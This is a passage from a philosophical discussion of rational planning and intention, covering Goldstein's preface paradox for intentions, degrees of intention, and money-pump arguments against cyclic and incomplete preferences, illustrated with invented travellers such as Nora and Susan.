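Morton argues in *Gibbard's Principle of Commitment* that the principle is either false or too weak for this purpose. He has no opinion on whether Canada's next prime minister will be a woman, and he believes that he has none. In a hyperstate he would have an opinion, but he couldn't drop the belief that he had none without changing his mind. He would therefore believe, for example, both that the prime minister will be a woman and that he has no opinion about it, which no sensible person would believe. If we count only hyperstates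 that a real person could be in, anyone in one would notice that their opinions were complete. The principle would then commit all of us to believing that our opinions are complete, which they obviously aren't.

If we count the peculiar hyperstates too, the principle is true, but it doesn't commit anyone to Gibbard's general claim, because that claim isn't part of every hyperstate. In one of the peculiar ones, a person might have settled every particular act and yet believe that some act, she can't say which, doesn't fit any factual property of the kind Gibbard needs.

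This objection does little harm to Nora's commitment to bring cash, because that commitment concerns a single step, not all possible acts. Morton's last point affects her more. He observes that many plans are reactions to our limitations, and that we would plan very differently if we were less limited. Nora plans to ask the vineyard when the last minibus leaves. In a hyperstate she would already have an opinion about the time, so she wouldn't need to ask. So what she would accept if every question were settled is a poor guide to how she should plan while many questions are still open.

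### Plans for situations that never arise

In his Tanner Lectures at Berkeley, *Thinking How to Live with Each Other*, Gibbard (2006) returned to the question of why plans should be consistent. As a first approximation, he answers that people can't carry out all of their plans if those plans are inconsistent. If he plans to be in Berkeley today and also on top of Mount Kenya, and believes he can't be in both places, then either that belief is false or one of his plans will fail.

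This doesn't explain what is wrong with inconsistent plans for situations that nobody will face. One of his examples is a puzzle about Russian roulette that he credits to Richard Zeckhauser. How much would you pay to remove the only bullet from a six-chamber revolver, and how much to remove one bullet if there were four? Most people would pay less in the second case. But with four bullets, the chance of survival is 1/3, the same as in a game where you play first with three bullets and then, if you survive, with two (1/2 × 2/3). Removing one of the four raises the chance to 1/2, and so does removing both bullets in the second round of the other game. If only the chances of survival and the money matter, you should pay as much to remove one of four bullets as to remove both when there are two, which is surely more than you would pay to remove one when it is the only bullet.

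Gibbard grants that critics dispute the principles behind this argument. He calls what the principles require "coherence" because he isn't sure that it is full consistency. If he is right about the case, most people's plans for it are flawed, even though hardly anyone will ever have to carry them out and no bookmaker will ever profit from them.

His fuller answer is that if a set of beliefs and plans is inconsistent, no complete plan for living fits it, whatever the world is like. He thinks this matters because judgments get their content from what they are and aren't consistent with. Nora's decision to walk to her hotel is a decision to walk partly because it rules out taking a taxi there. If she also decided to take a taxi the whole way, it would be unclear what she had decided.

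This explanation doesn't depend on any loss, so it also applies to plans that nobody will test. But it may not show that every inconsistency is a fault. Nora's intentions to be in Paris and in Rome at noon were clear enough for her to buy a ticket to each city, even though no complete plan could include both. Perhaps people's plans must be mostly consistent to have any content, but a few conflicts leave that content intact.

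Consistency also can't replace the instrumental requirement. On Tuesday, Nora's plan for the vineyard is consistent even though she hasn't decided to reserve a seat on the minibus, because she can still add that step. She is already committed to reserving one in Gibbard's sense, since she does so in every completed version of the plan that gets her to the dinner. But she has to turn that commitment into an intention by Thursday, because the minibus may fill up after that.

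## Twenty planned visits and money for nineteen

Nora's plan for the vineyard lacked a step. A plan can also contain more steps than its owner could carry out, and that isn't always a mistake. *A Preface Paradox for Intention* (Goldstein, 2016) describes Susan, who wants to see 20 cathedrals on a trip to Europe. She works out how and when to get to each one, then finds she can afford admission to only 19. But cathedrals close for special events and transport workers go on strike, so she is quite sure she will miss at least one anyway. She therefore keeps all 20 visits in her plan and also intends to skip at least one.

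Suppose each cathedral has an independent 10 percent chance of being closed on the day Susan plans to visit it. The chance that all 20 are open is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent, so she will probably never have to choose which one to give up. Her intentions resemble the beliefs of Nora's aunt, who believed every statement in her guidebook and also believed that the book contained mistakes.

### Which rule has to go

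Goldstein considers two rules for intentions, Agglomeration and *Noncontradiction*, which forbids people to intend an act and also intend not to do it. If Susan applied Agglomeration to one visit after another, she would come to intend to make all 20, which contradicts her intention to skip at least one. She can't obey both rules without changing her plan, yet the plan seems rational.

Goldstein keeps Noncontradiction and drops Agglomeration. No two of Susan's intentions contradict each other, because she can visit any one cathedral and still skip another. The contradiction appears only when she joins the 20 visits into a single intention, and without Agglomeration she doesn't have to. But Goldstein must also give up the stronger rule that all of a person's intentions be consistent as a set, which is part of what Bratman calls strong consistency.

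In Goldstein's other case, Sam makes 100 New Year's resolutions after careful research. She could carry them all out together. But an all-knowing demon tells her that at least one would be so bad for her that keeping all 100 would be worse than not keeping them all. The demon offers to thwart the bad one without telling her which, and gives her a button that cancels the offer. Sam decides not to press it, and adds to her journal that she intends to thwart one of her resolutions.

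Different rules explain why Susan and Sam should each not combine her own intentions into one. Susan would then intend something she believes impossible. Sam would intend something she believes is worse than the alternative, although she believes that keeping each single resolution is better than not keeping it. Goldstein connects this with Donald Davidson's view that an intention combines a desire with a belief that the act is a means to satisfying it. Susan's beliefs about what is possible don't agglomerate, and neither do Sam's beliefs about what is good.

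Shpall (2015), in *The Calendar Paradox*, independently found a puzzle similar to Susan's. Sherlock Holmes makes many plans for a month but believes he won't carry them all out. He doesn't *intend* to leave any of them undone, so we could solve his puzzle by allowing people to intend what they believe they won't do. Goldstein points out that this wouldn't help Susan, because she would still have contradictory intentions if she agglomerated.

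### Paying at the door

Suppose admission costs 10 euros, each visit is worth 20 euros to Susan, and she has 190 euros. If she pays at the door, she finds out whether a cathedral is open before she spends anything on it. She could also buy non-refundable tickets in advance. She can't afford 20, but an agency offers her credit. When the agency collects its 200 euros, her bank will charge her 15 euros for the overdraft.

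| What Susan does | Average number of visits | Average spending | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans 20 visits, pays at the door | 17.9 | 179 | 179 |
| Plans 19 visits, pays at the door | 17.1 | 171 | 171 |
| Buys 19 tickets in advance | 17.1 | 190 | 152 |
| Buys 20 tickets in advance on credit | 18.0 | 215 | 145 |

If she pays at the door, the plan she can't fully carry out is the best of the four. She pays only for the cathedrals she enters, and if all 20 are open, she stops when her money runs out.

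Buying all 20 tickets in advance leads to a sure loss. The agency can cause this loss just by selling her the tickets one at a time, because each looks like a good deal on its own. A ticket costs 10 euros, and a 90 percent chance of a 20-euro visit is worth 18. But with the bank's charge, the twentieth ticket costs her 25 euros and is worth at most 20, so she ends up at least 5 euros worse off than if she had bought 19, whichever cathedrals are open.

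She could avoid this loss by checking the total before she pays, without giving up any of the 20 visits in her plan. The loss also comes from the overdraft, not from the tickets she will probably waste on closed cathedrals. Sam is certain to waste some money too. But if she spends 10 euros preparing for each of her 100 resolutions, the demon thwarts exactly one, and each of the others is worth 50 euros to her, she spends 1,000 euros and gains 4,950, so she is right to pay, like the law-school applicant.

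### Intending to a degree

Goldstein's explanation is that intentions come in degrees between 0 and 1, as credences do, and that these degrees should obey the laws of probability. Someone fully intends an act when her degree of intention is high enough. Susan can then have a high degree of intention for each visit but a very low degree for making all 20.

The axioms also limit how strongly Susan can intend each visit. If her degree of intention to skip at least one is 1, her degrees for the 20 visits can add up to at most 19, or 0.95 each if they are equal. If fully intending something takes a degree of at least 0.9, she can still fully intend every visit. Nora's degrees for being in Paris and in Rome at noon can add up to at most 1, so they can't both be above one half. The theory therefore allows Susan's plan but not Nora's.

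But the number of acts doesn't seem to be what makes Susan's plan sensible. Suppose she had money for one of two cathedrals, and each had an even chance of being closed. She would still do best to plan both visits and pay at the door, yet the theory implies that she can't fully intend both at any threshold above one half. Goldstein finds it plausible that people don't intend a *small* number of acts that they can't combine. If so, we need another explanation of why planning both visits is sensible, and that explanation might also apply to the 20 visits.

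### The argument from dispositions

Goldstein first defends the probability axioms with an account of degrees of intention. He starts from David Manley and Ryan Wasserman's theory that a disposition is stronger the larger the proportion of relevant cases in which it manifests. He then takes three dispositions from Bratman's account of intention. A person who intends an act tends to do it, not to reconsider it, and to look for means to it. Her degree of intention is a weighted sum of the strengths of these dispositions.

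If each strength obeys the probability axioms, their weighted sum does too. Each strength is a proportion, so it is never negative. Strengths are also additive. If Nora is visiting the cathedral at nine in 60 of 100 versions of Saturday morning and is still in bed at nine in 30, she is doing one or the other in exactly 90, because she can't do both. As for logical truths, Goldstein argues that everyone trivially "goes to the shop or doesn't" in every case. People wouldn't ordinarily call that an intention, but he thinks this is only because it would be uninformative.

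Counting cases is harder for the other two dispositions. Nora can't both visit the cathedral and be in bed at nine, but she could look for means to both. The two sets of cases would then overlap, so she would look for means to at least one of these ends in fewer cases than the two sets' totals added together. Goldstein rules this out as irrational because Nora would intend means to contradictory ends, which violates Noncontradiction.

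The argument therefore assumes one of the rules that degrees of intention might have explained. Goldstein acknowledges this, but replies that he has not assumed Agglomeration, so he can still explain Susan's case. He adds that he applies Noncontradiction only to the premises someone actually uses when she reasons about what to do, while the probability axioms govern her standing dispositions. These replies are fair, but they don't answer someone like McCann, who doubts that inconsistent intentions are irrational.

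The choice of dispositions is also a problem. A climber may be wholly committed to reaching a summit that she would reach in only 5 cases out of 100. The first disposition would then be very weak, and Goldstein admits that the theory would underrate her intention. Counting attempts instead of successes would help, but he notes that it would complicate the argument for additivity.

### The argument from distance

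His second argument doesn't depend on any particular theory of what degrees of intention are. It adapts James Joyce's argument that incoherent credences are less accurate than they could be:

1. A *goal* is a complete and consistent description of what the agent does in one candidate for the best possible world.
2. The ideal intentions for a goal have degree 1 for every act it includes and degree 0 for every act it excludes.
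3. The distance between a person's intentions and the ideal is the sum of the squared differences, one for each act.
4. It is irrational to have degrees of intention if some others are closer to the ideal for *every* goal, provided that nothing beats those others in the same way.

Suppose Nora intends to visit a museum to degree 0.7 and intends not to visit it to degree 0.7. If the best world includes the visit, the ideal degrees are 1 and 0, and her squared distance from them is 0.3² + 0.7² = 0.58. If it doesn't, the ideal degrees are 0 and 1, and her squared distance is again 0.58. Degrees of 0.5 and 0.5 would be closer whichever world is best, with a squared distance of 0.50 in both cases. De Finetti proved that for any degrees that violate the probability axioms, there are degrees that obey the axioms and are closer to the ideal whichever world is best. He also proved that if degrees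 obey the axioms, no others are closer to the ideal in every case.

Goldstein derives the threshold from a points system like the one for outright beliefs. If a full intention earns *R* points when it fits the goal and loses *W* when it doesn't, the threshold is *W*/(*W* + *R*). If Susan intends each of the 20 visits to the same degree, she can fully intend them all only if *W* is less than 19 times *R*. He also argues that someone who fully settles on an act should conditionalise her other degrees on it, which raises her degree for every necessary means to 1.

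The distances measure how well intentions *match* a goal, not whether they help to achieve it. A distance of 0.58 instead of 0.50 doesn't make Nora lose money or miss a museum. Goldstein chooses matching deliberately, because of Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. In the puzzle, a billionaire will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon that will make you ill for a day. You don't have to drink it to get the money. If the best intentions were those with the best results, you should intend to drink it, but Goldstein thinks that this would be irrational. That may be right about the toxin, but people make plans largely for their results, and Susan's plan seemed rational because its results were good.

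The argument also counts against people who haven't decided. Suppose Nora plans neither to hear an opera on Saturday nor to stay away, and we assign degree 0 to both intentions. Her distance from either ideal is 1, so 0.5 for each would be better because it is closer to both. But she isn't half-committed to going, and she isn't looking for means to either option. Side effects raise the same difficulty. If Strategic Bomber's degree of intention for the children's deaths is close to 0, the axioms require his degree for their survival to be close to 1, although he is doing nothing to save them. Having no credence in either of two opposites may be a gap in someone's view of the world, but there is nothing wrong with leaving some things out of one's plans.

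### Trying, or visiting on a condition

Bratman could say that Susan, like the player who shoots at two targets, intends only to *try* to make each visit. Goldstein replies that this is less plausible for 20 detailed plans than for two shots, and asks what Susan would do if she learned that she couldn't even try to make them all. Shpall adds that Holmes might have plenty of evidence that he fails to carry out all his *intentions* each month, but no such evidence about the things he merely attempts. His doubts about the month would then be reasonable only if his plans were intentions.

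Richard Holton had already proposed "partial intentions" in a 2008 paper. He defines an intention as partial if the person also has at least one alternative intention that serves the same end. For example, someone who must return or renew his library books by tonight plans to drop them off on his way home, but also takes his laptop so that he can renew them online if he forgets. Holton's partial intentions have no numerical degrees. Goldstein objects that they don't fit Susan or Sam, whose plans are not alternative ways of reaching one end.

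Archer argues in *Do We Need Partial Intentions?* that Holton has described the kind of case that needs explaining without explaining it. Archer proposes that the borrower intends to try to return the books and intends to try to renew them. Holton had objected that someone who gets home with the books still in his bag never even tried to return them. Archer answers that such a person could still have intended to try, since people often forget to do what they intend.

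Archer explains why the borrower must pack both the books and the laptop by assuming that people try to do something only if they do everything in their power that they believe necessary for it. This demanding notion of trying is less useful for defending Susan. If she has 10 euros and two open cathedrals left, she must spend the money to try to visit the first and keep it to try to visit the second, so she can't try to visit both, which is the situation Goldstein asked about.

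In a review of Holton's *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, Ginet prefers to put conditions into the intentions. The borrower intends to return the books if he remembers, and to renew them online if he doesn't. Archer objects to a related analysis, on which the borrower intends to return the books and intends to renew them if he doesn't. In logic, "if I don't return them, I'll renew them" is equivalent to "I'll return them or renew them". Returning the books is enough to make that true, so Archer sees no reason for the borrower to pack the laptop. But a backup plan needs preparation because the first plan may fail, and by the time the borrower realizes he has forgotten the books, it will be too late to fetch the laptop.

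Susan could intend to visit each cathedral on the condition that it is open and she still has the money. She could carry out all 20 of these intentions, and agglomerate them, without spending more than 190 euros. The conditions also explain why her plan is safe if she pays at each cathedral's door but not at the agency, where she would have to pay before she knew whether they held. Nora could claim that she meant to go to Rome only if she wasn't in Paris, but a condition is part of someone's plan only if it guides what she does, and Nora bought both tickets without checking it.

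### Agglomeration in later theories

In later work with Beddor, Goldstein restores Agglomeration. They observe that it sounds incoherent to say that Ana intends to ski at Zermatt this winter and intends to ski at Chamonix, but doesn't intend to ski at both. On their theory, a rational person's intentions all answer a single question about what to do, so they agglomerate. Beddor and Goldstein acknowledge that Ana's plans for fifteen resorts might be a counterexample, and mention that they could add a threshold for degrees of intention to their theory. But a threshold would also allow the incoherent-sounding combination of intentions about two resorts. If Ana's degrees of intention for Zermatt and Chamonix are 0.9 each and independent, her degree for both is 0.81, so at a threshold of 0.85 she intends each but not both.

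Fullhart and Martinez (2023), in *Coherence as Joint Satisfiability*, propose a stricter general test. A set of attitudes is coherent if and only if there is a possible world in which the person has those attitudes and all of them are satisfied. An intention is satisfied when she carries it out. Susan fails this test as Goldstein describes her, because there is no possible world in which she visits all 20 cathedrals and also skips one. With the conditions included, she passes. If all 20 are open, she visits 19 and has no money left for the last, so she can skip it without violating her intention to visit it if she can still pay.

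## Preferences that run in a circle

Susan did well to leave her last decision until she knew which cathedrals were open. But deciding as one goes along can be costly for someone whose preferences run in a circle. Suppose Nora's hotel in Lyon has three free rooms at the same price. Room A is the largest, followed by B and then C. B has the best view, followed by C and then A. C is the quietest, followed by A and then B. Between any two rooms, Nora prefers the one that is better in two of these three respects, so she prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Philosophers call such preferences *cyclic*. As Rabinowicz shows in *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000), they arise naturally when people compare options in several respects.

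The receptionist gives Nora room A, then offers her C for an extra euro. She prefers C, so she pays. He then offers her B for another euro and A for a third, and she accepts both offers because she prefers each new room to the one she has. She is back in room A, 3 euros poorer. We assume the fees are too small to reverse any of her preferences between rooms. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, traces the first example of this kind to a 1955 paper by Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes, in which a university department exploits a professor's cyclic preferences between jobs.

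### Three ways to answer the receptionist

The offers form a tree with three forks. At each fork, Nora can refuse the offer, which ends the trading, or accept it and continue along the tree. If she refuses the first offer, she keeps A and pays nothing. If she refuses the second, she has C for 1 euro, and if she refuses the third, she has B for 2 euros. If she accepts all three, she has A again, for 3 euros.

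Someone who chooses *one step at a time* treats each offer as if it were the last. If Nora chooses this way, she accepts all three offers, because each gives her a room she prefers to the one she has.

Someone who uses *backward reasoning*, or backward induction, starts with the last choice and works back to the first. At the third fork, Nora would accept, because she prefers A for 3 euros to B for 2. So at the second fork, accepting would leave her with A for 3 euros, while refusing would leave her with C for 1. She prefers C for 1 euro, so she would refuse. Accepting the first offer will therefore get her C for 1 euro, which she prefers to A for nothing, so she accepts the first offer and refuses the second.

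Someone who chooses *resolutely* compares the results of all the available plans, picks a plan, and carries it out even if she would otherwise have preferred to depart from it. Nora can't pick the best result, because for each of the four there is another that she prefers. But she can follow a different rule, such as one Gustafsson uses, which forbids her to choose a result if she prefers some other result both to it and to everything she likes less than it. This rules out A for 3 euros, because she prefers A for nothing both to it and to B for 2 euros, the only result she likes less than A for 3. The rule allows the other three results, so she might plan to get B.

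| Way of choosing | Offer of C | Offer of B | Offer of A | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step at a time | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | A for 3 euros |
| Backward reasoning | Accepts | Refuses | Not made | C for 1 euro |
| Resolute, with a plan to get B | Accepts | Accepts | Refuses | B for 2 euros |

A plan protects Nora only if she keeps to it. If she plans to get B but reconsiders at the third offer, she will pay the last euro too.

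### Seeing the loss coming

The philosopher Frederic Schick objected in 1986 that someone who sees where the trades lead can refuse to keep trading. The table supports this, because only the version of Nora who ignores later offers pays for a room she could have kept for free.

Rabinowicz answered with a more persistent exploiter. The receptionist still makes three offers, but if Nora refuses one, his next offer repeats it. Her result now depends only on how many times she accepts. She will accept the last offer, whatever it is, because no others will follow. At the second offer, if she has already accepted once, accepting leads to A for 3 euros and refusing leads to B for 2. If she hasn't, accepting leads to B for 2 euros and refusing leads to C for 1. She accepts in both cases. So at the first offer, accepting leads to A for 3 euros and refusing leads to B for 2, and she accepts again.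 She takes all three offers, although she knows from the start that she will end up with A for 3 euros.

This calculation assumes that she would trust herself to choose rationally even after a mistake. Suppose she expects that if she accepts the first offer, she will foolishly refuse the next two and be left with C for 1 euro. If she refuses it, she expects to accept the other two and get B for 2 euros. She prefers the second outcome, so she should refuse the first offer. Accepting it would then be a mistake, and she expects to choose foolishly only after making that mistake. Gustafsson uses an example like this to show that her expectations can protect her. Rabinowicz had answered the general worry by saying that, in a short series, a confident person could dismiss one mistake as a lapse. But Dougherty points out in *A Deluxe Money Pump* that this doesn't help with people who have less confidence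 in themselves.

Dougherty's own pump doesn't require any predictions. Jones prefers strawberry ice cream to vanilla, chocolate to strawberry, and vanilla to chocolate. She has a pint of each. A seller offers her strawberry for her vanilla and a little money, then chocolate for strawberry, then vanilla for chocolate. Each trade replaces a pint with one she prefers, whatever she does about the other two, so she accepts all three. She again has a pint of each flavour, but less money.

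The argument assumes that her preference between two pints doesn't depend on what else is in her freezer, and that no choice affects the others. If accepting the first trade would cause her to accept the rest, and refusing it would cause her to refuse them, she should compare making all three trades with making none, and refuse the first. Dougherty concedes that the method doesn't work for options that people can't hold at the same time. The method therefore doesn't apply to Nora, who needs only one room.

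### Paying to be left alone

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, found a pump that works for single options and needs much less trust. In their version, Nora starts in room A, and accepting any offer ends the trading:

1. The receptionist offers to leave her in A for good if she pays 1 euro.
2. If she refuses, he offers to exchange A for B, free of charge.
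3. If she refuses again, he offers to exchange A for C, free of charge. If she refuses this too, she keeps A.

She reasons backward from the third offer, where she would take C. At the second offer, she is therefore choosing between B and C, and would take B. At the first, she is choosing between B and paying 1 euro for A, so she pays the euro. She could have kept A for free by refusing all three offers.

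Gustafsson shows that the argument doesn't require her to trust herself to choose rationally after a mistake. Suppose she could reach the third offer without choosing irrationally. She would take C there and could predict this at the second offer, so refusing B would have been irrational. But she can reach the third offer only by refusing B, which contradicts the supposition. Now suppose she could rationally reach the second offer. Since she can't rationally reach the third, she would have to take B. She would know this at the first offer, and refusing that offer would be irrational because she prefers A for 1 euro to B. But she can reach the second offer only by refusing the first, so this supposition fails too, and her only rational choice is to pay at the first offer.

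The argument needs these premises:

1. Nora prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and her preferences do not change during the offers.
2. She prefers A to B by enough of a margin to pay something for the difference, and she would rather not pay for nothing.
3. She knows from the start which offers will come.
4. What she may rationally choose at a fork depends only on what she can still reach from there.
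5. Wherever she can get without an irrational choice, she is rational, and trusts herself to be rational at other such points.
6. If someone's preferences would make her pay for what she could have kept for nothing, although she is otherwise rational and knows what is coming, those preferences are irrational.

The loss can be large. The receptionist could begin with more offers, each letting the guest pay another euro for a room she prefers to the one she then expects to get. Gustafsson describes a version in which the victim pays over a million dollars.

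He uses the same method to defend expected utility theory, which ranks uncertain prospects by the average utility of their outcomes, weighted by probability. For each axiom, he looks for a series of offers that would make someone who violates it pay for what she already has. He finds one for every axiom except continuity, which rules out infinite differences in value, among other things. For continuity, he finds only a near-pump, in which the exploiter collects a fixed payment but runs a tiny risk of having to give something in return.

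### Keeping to the plan

Defenders of resolute choice, such as Edward McClennen, deny that Nora should consider only the outcomes still available to her. She can plan to refuse all three offers and keep A without paying. The question is whether it is rational to refuse the third offer, when she can have C without paying and, apart from the plan, would prefer it to A.

David Gauthier suggested that one has a reason to act against one's preference in such cases, because carrying out the plan brings a better result than never having adopted it. Gustafsson replies that this reason no longer applies by the third offer. When Nora made her plan, the alternatives to keeping A for nothing were paying for it or ending up with B. At the third offer, the alternative is C, which she prefers to A. If her preferences already reflect everything she cares about, she has no reason left to refuse.

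Bratman's defence of good habits of not reconsidering helps only if Nora dismisses the receptionist without deliberating. It doesn't cover someone who has compared A with C and found that she prefers C.

McClennen's explanation, as Rabinowicz reports it, is that adopting a plan changes the planner's preferences. By the third offer, Nora would prefer A to C because she had committed to A. Gustafsson replies that she would then have escaped the money pump by giving up one of the three preferences that formed the circle. The argument was meant to show that she couldn't rationally keep all three, so her escape confirms its conclusion.

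A plan might instead make her unable to accept, as the ropes kept Odysseus from going to the Sirens. Gustafsson would then count binding herself as an extra option that the original tree didn't include. If we add that option, we can make it so expensive that she would rather pay the receptionist. Rabinowicz doesn't think resolute choice always changes the problem like this, because someone who carries out a plan still makes a real decision at each step.

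He still denies that rationality requires resoluteness. The ability to stick to plans is useful, and people have it to different degrees. But what Nora should do now depends on her present beliefs and values, including her beliefs about whether she will keep to a plan. If she knows that she won't, paying the euro may be the best she can do. Rabinowicz concludes that being open to exploitation over time doesn't by itself prove that someone is irrational.

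### A bad sequence of reasonable decisions

Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, turns this thought into a general objection. Each decision Nora made was the best one open to her, so any fault would have to lie in the sequence. But Hedden argues that "ought" applies only to decisions a person can make now. He imagines a hiker at a flooded creek who could get across but doubts that she can. It would be strange to call her irrational for not crossing, because what she ought to do depends on what she believes is under her control. Nora can't control today whether she will refuse a later offer. She can only *decide* today to refuse it, and she may have good reason to think that the decision won't last.

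Hedden compares such cases to Derek Parfit's story of a young Russian nobleman. At 20 he is a fervent leftist, but he knows he will be a fervent rightist by middle age. He can sign away 50,000 dollars of a future inheritance to the left now, and at 60 he will be able to give another 50,000 to the right. At each age, he prefers to make that age's donation, whatever he does at the other. Yet at both ages, he would rather keep all the money than make two donations that cancel out. Hedden thinks each decision can be rational, just as it can be rational for each of two prisoners to betray the other, even though both end up worse off than if they had kept quiet.

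Gustafsson accepts that Nora's first payment is rational, given her preferences. He objects to the preferences themselves, because they are why she can't count on keeping A. He also rejects the comparison with prisoners, who lose because they want different things. Nora wants the same things at all three offers and knows each time what she has already done, so she should be able to coordinate with herself.

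This is a good answer to the comparison, and it also distinguishes Nora from the nobleman. But it doesn't establish the sixth premise, that preferences are faulty if they cause such a loss. Hedden thinks cyclic preferences are irrational for a different reason. He argues that if there is more reason to want A than B, and more reason to want B than C, there must be more reason to want A than C, so reasons cannot support all three of Nora's preferences. She might reply that her reasons concern size, view and quiet, and don't add up to a single amount. The dispute would then be about how reasons combine, and her loss would be irrelevant to it.

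### All three keys on the desk

We can also remove the trades. The receptionist puts the keys to all three rooms on the desk and asks Nora to take one. Whichever she takes, she prefers another. Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, discusses this single-moment version, which Gustafsson proposed in 2013. Neither foresight nor a plan can help her here, because no offers follow.

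Levy objects that the argument also assumes that preferences between pairs settle what someone prefers when all three options are available. He uses John Broome's example of Maurice, who prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering in the Alps, mountaineering to staying at home, and staying at home to visiting Rome. Maurice thinks it would be cowardly to stay at home if his only alternative were the mountains. But if he can choose any of the three, he can happily go to Rome, because that would seem cultured rather than cowardly.

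Thoma (2017), in *Advice for the Steady*, adds that the rule "never choose an option if you prefer another" makes sense for people whose preferences are already in order. We therefore can't use it to show that preferences must be in order. If Nora instead followed the earlier rule, which ruled out only A for 3 euros, she could take any of the three keys.

Levy concludes that neither version shows anything wrong with cyclic preferences. That seems right about the version set at a single moment but too hasty about pumps that run over time. In the pump where Nora pays to be left alone, each decision is a choice between two results once she has predicted what she would do later, so she can't apply a special rule for choosing among three.

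Thoma also thinks the payment matters more than this version suggests. There seems to be nothing wrong with Nora ending up in any of the three rooms without paying, but something has gone wrong when she pays 3 euros for the room she started with. Thoma argues that no rule based only on preferences between whole outcomes could separate these two kinds of result. In the first series of offers, for example, B for 2 euros and A for 3 have the same standing, since Nora likes each better than one other result and less than two others. This claim is too strong, because Gustafsson's rule allows B for 2 euros and forbids A for 3.

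Her explanation of what has gone wrong is still attractive. Nora wants money, and she has given some away without getting anything else she wants. But on this account, Nora could avoid the loss without giving up her circular preferences, for instance by acting against one of them at the right moment. Thoma concludes that the argument supports acyclic preferences only for people who want their choice dispositions to stay the same over time and across contexts.

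### Rooms with a history

Maurice's preferences may not be cyclic. If "staying at home instead of going to the Alps" and "staying at home instead of going to Rome" are different outcomes, he is comparing four outcomes, and his preferences rank them without a cycle. Nora could try the same defence by saying that "A, paid for when I could have kept it for nothing" is worse than simply having A with one euro less. If she also likes it less than B, she will refuse to pay the receptionist to leave her alone.

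Taken far enough, this move would remove every circle. If the description of each room includes everything Nora gave up on the way to it, no outcome ever comes up twice, so any series of trades is consistent with acyclic preferences and the requirement forbids nothing. Broome therefore proposed that two outcomes count as different only if someone could rationally prefer one to the other. In Gustafsson's version, they count as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them. This wording allows for options that a person may rationally leave unranked.

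Maurice passes this test, since it is reasonable to care about being a coward. So does the mother in Mark Machina's example, who tosses a coin to decide which of her two children gets a treat. She had no preference between the children before the toss, but afterwards she prefers to give the treat to the winner. The history matters because the toss makes the result fair. A guest who paid a euro every night to change rooms for variety would also pass, even if she was back in room A on the fourth night, because she would have had the variety she paid for.

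Gustafsson thinks that Nora fails the test if she cares, for its own sake, about not being a money pump. When the receptionist offered her C, then B, then A, she had already lost the chance to keep A for nothing by the time of the last offer, so that loss was a sunk cost. In the version where she pays to be left alone, that chance still seems open at the first offer. But she can predict that she would take B next, so Gustafsson says that she should regard the chance as already lost. He also denies that adopting a plan gives her any reason to value keeping to it.

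The point about sunk costs is persuasive, but the claim about plans is more doubtful, because Bratman's work on self-governance suggests that people can reasonably care about continuity between earlier and later decisions. For someone who does, "A, as I planned" may be a different outcome from "A", and she may prefer it to C. Gustafsson acknowledges that his limit departs from a purely formal decision theory by restricting what people may rationally care about. Anyone who thinks rationality imposes no such restrictions will reject the limit, but will then have trouble saying what would count as a circle.

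## Options that an agent leaves unranked

Nora's preferences among the three rooms were circular, but she had a preference between any two of them. People often face a choice without having any preference. Suppose Nora has a ticket for Saturday's opera, and a friend offers her a place in a cooking class that evening in exchange. Nora has thought about both and doesn't prefer either to the other.

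Suppose a woman has no preference between an opera ticket and a class, and adding a euro to either doesn't change that. If she considered them equally good, the smallest improvement to either would decide the matter, as an extra euro would decide between two identical tickets. The opera and the class are therefore *unranked*. Standard decision theory excludes this with an axiom called *completeness*, which says that, for any two options, a rational person either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. In 1962 the game theorist Robert Aumann called it "perhaps the most questionable" axiom of utility theory, as quoted in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023). In psychology, *Choices without preferences* (2025) rejects the axiom both as a description of people and as a norm for them.

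The test with the extra euro assumes that Nora's other preferences are consistent. If she were indifferent between the opera and the class, and preferred the opera with a euro to the opera alone, consistency would require her to prefer the opera with a euro to the class. She doesn't, so either she isn't indifferent or her preferences are inconsistent. *Small amendment arguments* (Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, 2025) derives the exact conditions of rationality under which such tests reveal unranked options, and concludes that the tests need not reveal any obstacle to choosing rationally.

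### There and back again

Suppose Nora knows that her friend will make two offers. The friend will first offer the class in exchange for the opera ticket. If Nora accepts, the friend will then offer to return the ticket in exchange for the class and 1 euro. Nora may accept the first offer, because she doesn't prefer the opera to the class. She may also accept the second, because she doesn't prefer the class to the opera with 1 euro less. If she accepts both, she will have paid 1 euro to get back a ticket she could have kept.

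The friend doesn't have to lose the euro, since she may also stop after the first swap, having only exchanged a class for an opera ticket. Gustafsson therefore doubts that anyone would use this to make money.

Nora could protect herself by swapping only for things she strictly prefers. But suppose the friend's second offer is instead to take back the class and return the ticket plus a euro. If Nora follows her cautious rule, she refuses the first offer and keeps the opera ticket. She loses nothing she owned, but she misses the chance to have the ticket and a euro.

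### Paying to avoid a later choice

To turn the first case into an argument for completeness, Gustafsson needs a series of offers in which rationality *requires* Nora to lose. He begins by arguing that the first swap is irrational:

1. It is irrational to make both swaps when she knows what is coming.
2. If a sequence of choices is irrational, and the person's beliefs and preferences are not, at least one of the choices is irrational.
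3. The second swap is not irrational, because she doesn't prefer the class to the opera at a cost of 1 euro.
4. So if she makes both swaps, the first one is irrational.
5. Whether a choice is rational now cannot depend on what she will in fact do later. So the first swap is irrational even if she would refuse the second.

Nora should therefore refuse to swap an option for a later choice that might leave her with a worse version of it and can't get her anything she prefers to it. This precaution saves her from the first series of offers, but Gustafsson uses it against her in another one. She again starts with the opera ticket, and accepting any offer ends the series:

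1. She can pay 1 euro to keep the ticket.
2. If she refuses, she can pay 2 euros to keep it.
3. If she refuses again, she can swap it for the class, free of charge.
4. If she refuses that too, she can swap it for the class and pay 1 euro. Otherwise she keeps the ticket and pays nothing.

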